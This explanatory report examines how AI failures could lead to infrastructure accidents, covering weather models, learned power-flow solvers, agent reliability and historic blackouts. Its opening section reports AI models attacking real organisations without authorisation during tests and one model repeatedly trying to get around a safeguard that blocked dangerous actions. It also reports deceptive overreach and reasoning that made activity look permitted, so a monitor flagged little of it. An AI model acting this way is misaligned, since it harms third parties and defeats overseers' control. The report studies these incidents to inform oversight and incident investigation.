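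Part of the evidence came from replaying the incidents with changes. When researchers made it clearer in replays of the most serious incident that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had originally recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when replays included hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had originally stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most of the replays. Across all four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

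The incidents were not attacks in the usual sense, because nobody intended to harm the organisations. However, people had instructed the models to attack something, and the victims would have seen a break-in. The models had no separate goal, which suggests a malfunction, but their developer judged them misaligned. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which gave people ample time to intervene, but nobody did because nobody had noticed. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, about three months after the earliest ones occurred.

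If one of the organisations had been a water company and homes had lost their supply, the draft definition would probably have covered the accident, because people had set the task in good faith, the action was wrong for the task, and the models had used an open connection without evading any control. But Anthropic also ran a few replays with a safeguard from its commercial products that blocks dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks with similar actions, which the safeguard also blocked. If the safeguard had been present in the original test, the same tendency would have looked like evasion and fallen outside the definition, so the classification would depend on whether a safeguard was in place.

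This is the best evidence for the third view. It shows that a single label can leave out a cause, but Anthropic could still separate the set-up error from the models' conduct quite clearly once it had looked closely. An accident report could list both, as air accident reports list several contributing factors, and a definition of malfunction could include misaligned conduct that stops short of evasion.

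In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe, with both overreach and dishonesty. Because the internet access was not a set-up error and the behaviour involved deception, it would be hard to call this a malfunction.

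### Who investigates, and what they fix

Whether an incident is labelled a malfunction, an attack or a loss of control affects who takes charge of it. Police and security agencies investigate attacks. A blackout from faulty equipment normally goes to the utility's engineers and its regulator. The people with the skills to investigate a suspected loss of control mostly work for the developer or for a few specialist organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner first investigated the July incidents themselves, and Anthropic then gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

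An accident at a utility could need investigators who know the grid and investigators who know AI models. A grid engineer can spot a frozen sensor but may never have studied a model's written reasoning. That reasoning is also unreliable evidence. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". When researchers applied one of Anthropic's monitoring systems to the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% once they removed the model's reasoning, which had made the activity look permitted. Investigators therefore need the original inputs, a log of actions and a way to rerun the same model under changed conditions. The utility holds the inputs, but usually only the developer can preserve the model.

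The remedies differ too. In July, Anthropic planned mainly to change the set-up by checking network connections before tests, watching the tests more closely and demanding more of outside vendors. It also promised more training to correct Mythos 5's conduct. By September, training had become a much larger part of the response. Anthropic was repairing flawed training tasks and adding impossible ones that reward a model for stopping. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more such material averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic concluded that it had been a mistake to leave out early versions of these tasks.

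Closing the internet connection would have prevented the four incidents, but the models would still have had the same tendencies in later tasks. A utility that treats misaligned conduct as a fault may tighten one agent's permissions and leave the developer's other customers exposed. If it mistakes a fault for an attack, it may spend a week searching for an intruder while the sensor is still frozen. A duty to report should therefore depend on the harm, which is visible on the first day. The cause can take much longer to establish. Anthropic needed about six weeks to revise its first account, even with full access to its own models.

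## How AI models fail at infrastructure tasks

Newer AI models usually do better on infrastructure tasks, but much of the improvement comes from changing what the model produces or from checking its answer, and on some measures even the most capable models have improved very little. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured errors in the weather forecasts that utilities use for planning, in neural networks that set generator output, and in language-model agents. Developers who leave accidents off their risk lists can argue that better models will make ordinary errors rare, and these experiments test parts of that argument.

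### Record-breaking weather

Utilities use weather forecasts to predict demand, but a weather model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the most dangerous days. Suppose one model's temperature forecast is off by one degree in ordinary hours and by ten degrees in the one hour in a thousand that sets a record. Its average error is 1.009 degrees. A second model that is off by one degree in every hour, including record hours, has an average error of 1.000 degrees. A buyer comparing these averages would see almost no difference between the models.

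Errors tend to grow in extreme weather partly because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Record-breaking weather is by definition outside past experience. The training target also contributes, because developers trained many early AI weather models to minimise the squared error of a single forecast. The forecast that does this is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes.

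Suppose tomorrow morning has an 80% chance of 30°F and a 20% chance of 10°F. Forecasting the average, 26°F, gives an expected squared error of 64, compared with 80 for a forecast of 30°F, so training to minimize squared error favors 26°F even though that temperature will not occur. If Santee Cooper's demand rises by 100 megawatts for each degree the temperature falls, even over so wide a range, the utility would be 1,600 megawatts short at 10°F if it had planned for 26°F.

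*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier finding by Zhang and others that AI models forecast record heat, cold and wind less well than physics-based models. It compared Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each model forecast up to ten days ahead from 708 starting times in 2022. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and month.

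| Model | Heat records missed | Cold records missed | Wind records missed | False alarms: heat | False alarms: cold | False alarms: wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 49% | 62% | 65% | 46% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% | 50% | 43% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% | 50% | 37% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% | 29% | 22% | 36% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of forecast records that did not happen. HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but most of the heat and wind records it forecast did not happen. Zhang's comparison scored only cases where a record occurred, which favours a model that forecasts records too often. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that also counts false alarms, the AI models did better than HRES at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss,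 while a utility preparing for a deep freeze would want misses to count more than false alarms.

In further analysis, they found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in how much correction they needed. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reached a similar result, with GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, giving the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. This is encouraging because a utility can use past data to correct a forecast that is regularly too mild, as long as the forecast contains some warning of the extreme.

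A newer type of AI model avoids much of the problem by producing dozens of possible forecasts instead of one average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models on record heat in 2022 and compared them with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. The two models were WeatherNext 2, which Santee Cooper is adopting, and an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast.

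Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also accurate. Records happened about 0.97 times as often as it forecast, compared with 1.48 times for ECMWF. A standard statistical correction cut ECMWF's share of missed records to 9% to 16%, about level with the AI models, but the AI models still scored better on measures that also count false alarms.

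This largely overturns the earlier conclusion about heat. Cold and wind, which matter most in an ice storm, remain open questions because Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year. Their results also depended on what they used as the true temperature. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, 50% to 52% of records still exceeded every forecast from the AI models, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF. Part of the gap between forecasts and station readings arises because each forecast covers a grid square up to about 28 kilometres across, while a station measures one spot. But a utility's customers also experience the temperature at particular spots.

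How the utility uses the forecasts also matters. If it averages WeatherNext 2's 64 possible temperatures and passes only the average to its demand model, the model again receives 26°F for the cold morning in the example.

### Cheap answers that break physical limits

A grid operator uses a demand forecast to decide how much each power plant should produce. The standard calculation, AC optimal power flow, searches for the cheapest plan that meets demand and keeps every voltage, line and generator within its limits. It is slow on a large grid, so researchers train neural networks on thousands of solved cases to estimate the answer for new demand figures in a fraction of the time.

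The cheapest plan usually runs some equipment up to its limit, so even a small error can exceed that limit. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts. A distant plant sells power for $20 per megawatt-hour over a line that can carry 100 megawatts, and a local plant charges $50. The best plan takes 100 megawatts from the distant plant and 50 from the local one, at a cost of $4,500 an hour. If a neural network outputs 103 and 47 instead, it is off by only 3 megawatts. Its plan costs $4,410 an hour, which looks 2% better on price alone, but it overloads the line.

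Developers often add a penalty for breaking limits during training. This discourages violations in the training examples but does not guarantee that the limits will hold in other cases. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) showed in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* that such networks can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. They tested three methods on a standard model of a small grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The training cases were all normal operating conditions. The test cases included 1,000 with loads within 10% of normal and 1,000 of each of four unfamiliar kinds.

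| Condition | DeepOPF: answers within all limits | PINN: answers within all limits | FSNet: answers within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Load moved between areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

An operator who tested DeepOPF or PINN only in ordinary weather would have had no reason to expect it to fail completely in extreme weather. Both methods date from 2022. FSNet, a more recent method, did far better, which supports the view that newer methods make fewer dangerous errors. However, the improvement came from having FSNet search for an answer within the limits each time it runs, not from training on more data.

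Afrin and Ardakanian got a similar gain by adding a check on the neural network's output. A conventional calculation works out the resulting voltages and currents. If any limit is broken, the program adjusts the settings to reduce the violation, using up to 40 of these calculations per case. With this addition, all three methods stayed within limits in every test. They took 64 to 70 milliseconds per case, compared with about 220 for a conventional solver.

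The grid in this experiment was tiny, and the method is not guaranteed to find a safe answer. The check also uses the same demand and equipment data as the neural network. If a sensor froze, the check could work correctly and still approve a plan based on outdated readings.

Results also depend on how strictly researchers define a limit. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) tested four learned models by changing the description of a problem in ways that should have a known effect on the answer. None of the models' predictions met its tolerances of one millionth of a standard unit, which for power meant about 100 watts on a high-voltage grid. Afrin and Ardakanian allowed a generator to exceed its limit by 0.1%, and they judged the answer only after a conventional calculation had balanced supply and demand. Different rules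 can therefore partly explain why the failure rate is 100% in one experiment and nearly zero in another.

Developers also have to trade safety against cost. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) reported a method that reduced violations by a factor of 6.7 compared with another method, but the gap between its cost and that of the cheapest plan was 1.1 times as large. Most operators would accept that trade-off, but some violations remained.

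### Putting a ceiling on the worst error

Thousands of successful tests can miss the combination of customer demands that produces a neural network's worst answer. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that covers every combination in which each customer's demand is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The method calculates how large or small each number inside the network could become.

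Engineers can calculate the worst overload a small neural network could cause without running any test cases. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero. If x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, the unit's output must lie between 0 and 2. If the network then sets the flow on a power line to 90 megawatts plus 6 times that output, the flow can't exceed 102 megawatts. On a line with a limit of 100 megawatts, the worst overload is therefore 2 megawatts.

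In a larger network, the calculated ceilings on the worst violation tend to be too high, because the method allows for combinations of values that can't occur together. The verification software can split the range of demands into smaller pieces and calculate a tighter ceiling for each. It then runs a binary search, repeatedly trying to prove that no violation exceeds a chosen size. A proof lowers the ceiling to that size, and a counterexample shows that the worst violation is at least that large. If the software runs out of time, the last proven ceiling still holds.

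Giraud and colleagues also built a faster version of this calculation into the training, so that the network learned to reduce its worst possible violations as well as its average error. They tested it on grids of 57 to 793 buses, and the plans achieved at least 95.8% of the best possible cost performance. In one of the two designs, the neural network produced the generator settings and a conventional calculation worked out the rest. In that design, the new training cut the worst possible violation of generator power limits by at least 55%. The worst voltage violation at a generator fell to no more than 0.1 of the nominal voltage on every grid, and to zero on the 118-bus grid.

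An operator can use the proven ceiling to decide how large a margin to leave, but the network is still not safe to use alone, because a violation of up to a tenth of the nominal voltage would be serious. The proof also holds only for the range of conditions that the researchers chose, so it doesn't apply if a cold spell pushes demand to 105% of its nominal value, or if a storm takes out a line and changes the grid.

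### Grid control after an unfamiliar outage

A grid controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation for the next one. Researchers train some controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that led to higher scores. The best-known trials are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French transmission operator RTE began in 2019. In each simulated five-minute step, a program can switch a line, change a generator's output or rearrange connections inside a substation. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect, and the run ends if the grid collapses.

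Changing the connections in a substation costs almost nothing and can relieve an overloaded line, but the number of options grows quickly. If a total of ten lines, generators and loads can each connect to either of two metal bars, there are 2⁹, or 512, different arrangements. A program can train on only a small share of the combinations across a whole grid.

Possible outages multiply in the same way. A grid with 200 lines has 200 possible single-line outages but 19,900 possible pairs, and power flows through the remaining lines differently after each one. In 2020, RTE made the contests harder by adding a simulated opponent that disconnects lines without warning. Entrants could train their programs against this kind of opponent, so a good score shows that a program can cope with unexpected outages of a familiar type. It is weaker evidence that the program could cope with the combination of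 failures an ice storm might cause.

Successful entries typically left the grid alone while its lines were well below their limits. When a line approached its limit, they simulated several possible actions and then chose one. Much of their reliability therefore came from a physics-based simulator that checked the learned part, much as in Afrin and Ardakanian's experiment. The scores are also averages, so a program that kept the grid running in 95 of 100 simulated weeks might do well in a contest, but a utility would not accept five blackouts in two years.

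*Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) measured the effect of unseen outages on a related kind of model, which plans generator output in one step. The model was trained on complete grids and tested on grids with one component removed. Its plans' costs stayed about as close to the optimum as those from a common simplified calculation, which are typically 3% to 4% off. But the plans broke physical limits by more than they had on the complete grids, which an operator who looked only at cost would miss.

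*A hard-constrained NN learning framework* proposes one remedy, which is to estimate how power reroutes when a line is lost using a standard formula, so that the neural network has to learn only a correction to that estimate. The correction may vary less between outages than the full answer does.

Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Organising AI for safety*, reviewed proposals for AI control of microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main one. They found that this use of AI was still mostly at the research stage. They argue that a learned controller can adapt only within the bounds of its training data, whereas an experienced operator can improvise. If they are right, training on more simulated outages will mainly help a controller handle the kinds of outage its developers simulated. They also suggest that a controller that adapts smoothly could loosen the tight coupling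 that Perrow blamed for accidents, though it would make the interactions between components more complex. Their argument is conceptual and gives no failure rates.

### Language-model agents that succeed only sometimes

A language-model agent can complete a task in the morning and fail at the same task in the afternoon. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this separately from average success. For a single task, they calculated the consistency of the outcome as:

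Consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents can both succeed in 80% of attempts but differ in consistency. If one always completes the same 80 of 100 maintenance tasks and always fails at the other 20, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of completing each task, its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. Engineers can identify the first agent's 20 bad tasks in testing and give them to someone else. They can't do this for the second agent because it could pass a test on any task and fail at the same task the next day.

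A high consistency score is not enough, though, since an agent that misread a frozen sensor every time would also score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured three other properties. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when the wording, data format or working conditions change. *Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is how often an agent breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are.

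Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general assistance tasks, which involved web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

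Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Consistency stayed low even among the newest models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so its attempts vary more. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still caused failures, although the latest models generally handled rewording somewhat better.

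Agents in the experiment handled broken tools well, but the faults included failed connections, login problems and tool errors, most of which produce a visible sign that something is wrong. A frozen sensor keeps sending a plausible number, and an agent that retries after an error message could still accept that number without question. The result is therefore little evidence that an agent would have prevented the ice storm accident.

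Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall accuracy more closely, but they were not always better at identifying their own mistakes. Suppose an agent gives every recommendation a confidence of 80%, and 80% of them are right. Its confidence is accurate on average, but a dispatcher who has time to check only one recommendation in five can't use it to choose which ones to check. Recent models had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks. They showed no noticeable improvement on the general tasks, and some of the newest models were worse.

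The models improved most clearly at following rules. The most recent ones broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common type of violation. This is the experiment's best support for the idea that ordinary development reduces harmful errors, since the rule-breaking that developers most want to prevent became rarer.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any of the 15, so these results don't measure how often today's agents fail. The trend is more informative than the scores, and newer models would have to break from it to become consistent. The tests were also too small to measure rare errors, because five attempts at 26 tasks give only 130 trials, and ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

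None of the tasks involved a power grid, a pump or industrial control code. A general agent might do worse on such work because the equipment is specialised, or better because a utility could restrict the agent to a narrow set of actions. *SoK* (Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review mainly about attacks, describes infrastructure as hard to reproduce in a laboratory because operators work with old equipment and with models whose inner workings they can't inspect, and they can't stop the service to run a test. A useful test of an alarm assistant like EPRI's aLLarMa would therefore include degraded sensor data, missing information and the time pressure of an emergency.

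Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same research team, suggests that moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews the output, but that an agent acting alone must be much more reliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably would be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an automatic controller. Human review helps only if the reviewer checks the output, which the dispatchers in the ice storm had no time to do.

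### Teams of agents that check less

Developers increasingly divide large jobs among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that these agents often made each other's mistakes worse instead of catching them. The main experiment compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and each programmer wrote one.

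Researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, which are fatal if missed, and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so treating even the minimum of 27 test patients needed to catch 95% of cases brings the average to $1,445.

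With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times, so the large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

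To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points. They attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others.

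This explanation fits the sepsis task well but is less certain elsewhere. In a second task, the agents built a news recommendation program that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams again did worse, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The goals also conflict, so a team's lower score could partly reflect a greater willingness to save money as well as a failure to check.

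As a remedy, having agents review each other's code made little difference, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification before work began. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. It was less effective with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where the team stayed 8 points behind the single agent.

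A utility could have the same problem if it used a team of agents to write control software. One agent might write the code that filters sensor readings, another the code that calculates line limits, and a third the screen that displays recommendations. Each part could pass its own tests even if no agent had tested how all three together handle a frozen sensor reading. Engineers already assign someone to test the complete system for this reason, and the experiment suggests that they should do the same when AI agents write the code.

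All five models came from Anthropic, which has since released newer ones, including Mythos 5. In the experiment, more capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps between team and single-agent performance. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, only 3 points, on the news task. A utility could not have predicted how a team of agents would do on one of these tasks by testing a single agent, or by testing a team only on the other task.

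## How a model's error becomes a blackout or plant accident

An ordinary AI error could lead to a blackout that kills more than 50 people, but only if several safeguards also fail. Grid operators expect equipment to break and plan for it, so most errors lead only to extra costs or a near miss. The dangerous errors tend to use up a safety margin without anyone noticing, and a later fault then causes the damage.

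### How a wrong output uses up the margin

A wrong output reaches the grid as a forecast, a recommendation or a command. If a demand forecast is too low, the utility schedules too few power plants. Reserve plants normally cover the gap, but they may fail if the cold that raised demand also freezes their equipment. A dispatcher reviews a recommendation before acting on it and can compare it with other readings or phone a neighbouring utility, but this check is weak if every screen relies on the same frozen sensors. No person checks a closed-loop command, so engineers limit what the controller can do. Those limits don't help if the software calculates them from the same bad readings.

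The next safeguard against an error that gets through these checks is the N-1 criterion, the main rule of grid operation. Operators must run the grid so that it would stay within its emergency limits after losing its most important generator or line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that after any such loss, operators had at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid to survive the next one.

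Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 500 megawatts in an emergency. If they carry 900 megawatts in total, each carries 300, and if one fails, the other two can safely carry 450 each. Now suppose a model misreads the sensors, as in the ice storm, and recommends sending 1,200 megawatts through the lines to supply neighbouring areas as well. Each line would carry 400 megawatts, 80% of its limit, so no overload alarm would sound. But if one line failed, the other two would have to carry 600 each and would overload. The three lines can safely carry at most 1,000 megawatts, so following the model's advice would break the N-1 rule even if no line failed.

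Control rooms run a program called contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important component in turn. It would catch this mistake if its data were correct. The rule also gives less protection when failures have a shared cause. The Task Force noted that several failures in one area are likely to be linked. Ice can bring down all three lines in the same hour. Operators run a few parts of the grid to survive two simultaneous losses, for example where two lines share towers.

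### The first seconds after a large loss

Suppose the lines overload and disconnect, cutting a region off from 2 gigawatts (GW) of generation. Europe's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and stays there only while generation matches demand. When generation falls short, the spinning turbines and generators make up the difference from the energy of their own motion, so they slow down. The frequency starts to fall at this rate:

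Rate = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall, and S is the total rated capacity of the connected machines. H is their inertia, expressed as the number of seconds they could supply their full rated output from their stored kinetic energy alone. With f0 = 50 Hz, ΔP = 2 GW, H = 4 seconds and S = 40 GW, the rate is 100/320, or about 0.31 Hz per second.

The formula follows from the energy stored in the machines. They hold 4 × 40 = 160 gigawatt-seconds, and the shortfall uses up 2 of these, or 1.25%, every second. Because the energy of a spinning object is proportional to the square of its speed, the speed at first falls by half that percentage, 0.625% per second. At 50 Hz, the frequency therefore falls by about 0.31 Hz per second.

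If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds. Around that level, relays in continental Europe start disconnecting blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. Turbine controls usually slow or stop the fall first by feeding in more steam or water. They have less time on a grid with a lot of solar power, because solar panels connect through electronics that normally add no inertia. If H were 2 seconds instead of 4, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds.

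No operator can react that quickly. If a utility relies on people to take over from a faulty AI system, they have to know that something is wrong and act earlier, in the minutes or hours after the margin has gone but before the power goes out.

### The alarm that failed in 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 shows how a silent software fault can waste that time, with no attacker and no AI involved. At 14:14, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working. It had stalled on one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The cause was a race condition, a programming error that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular moment. The Register (2004) reported that a team went through about a million lines of code and had to slow the system down to reproduce the crash. They found the error about eight weeks after the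 blackout.

FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn that the alarms had failed. Two servers then crashed, and screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts of the flow on important lines kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, much like the frozen sensors in the ice storm. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working.

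Most of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting correct data, which operators could have found by searching through their screens. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's staff had seen no alarm, so they dismissed the first call and saw no problem after the second. The regional coordinator, which was supposed to provide a second check, had trouble with its own analysis software until 15:41. A minute later, a FirstEnergy operator told the technicians that something seemed seriously wrong.

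By then FirstEnergy had lost three major lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying a load within its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44% of that limit. After the first loss, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, so FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct a problem it didn't know about. As each line failed, its power moved to the others and then to smaller lines, which heated up, sagged and failed too.

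At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected and set off a cascade, in which each failure overloads or disables the next component. Protective relays sped up the cascade. A relay disconnects a line when it measures the high current and low voltage typical of a short circuit, but a badly overloaded line can produce the same readings. Many relays therefore disconnected lines that had no fault. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

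FirstEnergy's staff had 112 minutes between the alarm failure and the loss of Sammis-Star, but once the cascade started, nobody could have stopped it by hand. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service. To do that, an operator would have had to deliberately black out part of a city while the screens showed nothing wrong.

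People disagreed about how much the software was to blame. GE Energy (2004), which supplied it, objected to accounts that called it the cause and pointed out that operators had access to accurate information. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, argued in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the causes lay in what people and organisations had decided or failed to do, and that blaming a tree or an alarm processor was pointless. The Task Force's security group concluded that a software failure "may have significantly contributed" to the blackout. This is the most reasonable reading, because the fault overloaded no lines but kept operators from acting while they still could. An AI developer could make GE's argument after an accident in which dispatchers had correct readings on another screen.

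The security group found no evidence of an attack, although a statement attributed to al-Qaeda had claimed responsibility within days.

Restoring power took up to four days in parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Operators normally restart a dead grid in small sections, using generators that can start without outside power, and keep supply and demand balanced in each section. After a nuclear reactor shuts down, neutron-absorbing substances build up in its fuel and can prevent a restart for up to two days. The operating units at Pickering, near Toronto, rejoined the grid between August 20 and 29.

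A forecasting model could also make restoration harder. When power returns to a cold neighbourhood, the heaters switch on together, so demand is well above normal for the time of day. A model trained on ordinary days would probably underestimate that demand, and an operator relying on that forecast could overload the section and black it out again.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal had Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, and operators had little time to react. In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel (ENTSO-E, 2026). The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, and its list includes neither an AI error nor an attack.

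The main problem was excessive voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which builds up the electric and magnetic fields around equipment but does no useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up, while generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. Around midday, operators calmed oscillations on the grid by following an agreed procedure, but this also left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

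ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists three large losses of generation in Spain, at 12:32:57, 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, totalling about 2 GW. EPRI (2025), using earlier figures, put the total at 2.2 GW. The loss was close to the shortfall in the worked example, but Spain and Portugal were connected to the rest of Europe, where far more spinning machines shared it. The greater danger was that generators stopped absorbing reactive power when they disconnected, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected to prevent damage. By 12:33:21 the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, put the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first large loss.

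Several safeguards were present but didn't fit the problem:

- The grid had met the N-1 rule all morning, according to the operators' own calculations.
- Automatic systems disconnected customers, which helps when there is too little power. It could not stop a rise in voltage, and may have added to it by reducing the load on the lines.
- Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.
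- Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

In the 2003 blackout, operators had nearly two hours to act but didn't know they needed to. Operators in 2025 could see the voltage swinging from about 10:30, but the final rise was too fast for them to switch the shunt reactors by hand. A simple automatic switch could have acted sooner, so putting a person in charge of every action would not always make a grid safer.

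The Spanish findings also suggest how AI could contribute to such a blackout. ENTSO-E found that some generators changed their output so abruptly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment in or out. Software that adjusts output in response to predicted prices, like the utility software in Arnold and Toner's scenario, could order such changes, and a change that makes commercial sense for the plant might still be dangerous for the grid.

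### Shutdown systems in process plants

Unlike a grid, most chemical plants can stop without cutting off an essential service. Engineers therefore give a plant an independent shutdown system alongside its ordinary controller. The controller keeps temperatures, pressures and levels where the operator wants them. The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. If an AI controller overheats a vessel, the shutdown system cuts off the heat regardless of the cause.

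If a faulty controller pushes a vessel towards danger once a year, and the shutdown system fails in one of every 100 such cases, the plant can expect an accident about once a century. If an AI controller makes ten times as many dangerous errors, the expected interval falls to ten years. The shutdown system reduces the harm from a controller's errors, but more errors still lead to more accidents.

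The calculation also assumes that the two systems fail independently. If they share a sensor and it freezes, the controller makes its mistake just as the shutdown system stops working. A similar double failure destroyed much of the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck, so the control room saw a steady level while a pipeline kept filling the tank. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months before the accident. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because staff had left it without the padlock that held its test lever in place. The petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded. Nobody died, but 43 people were injured, and the accident cost about £1 billion.

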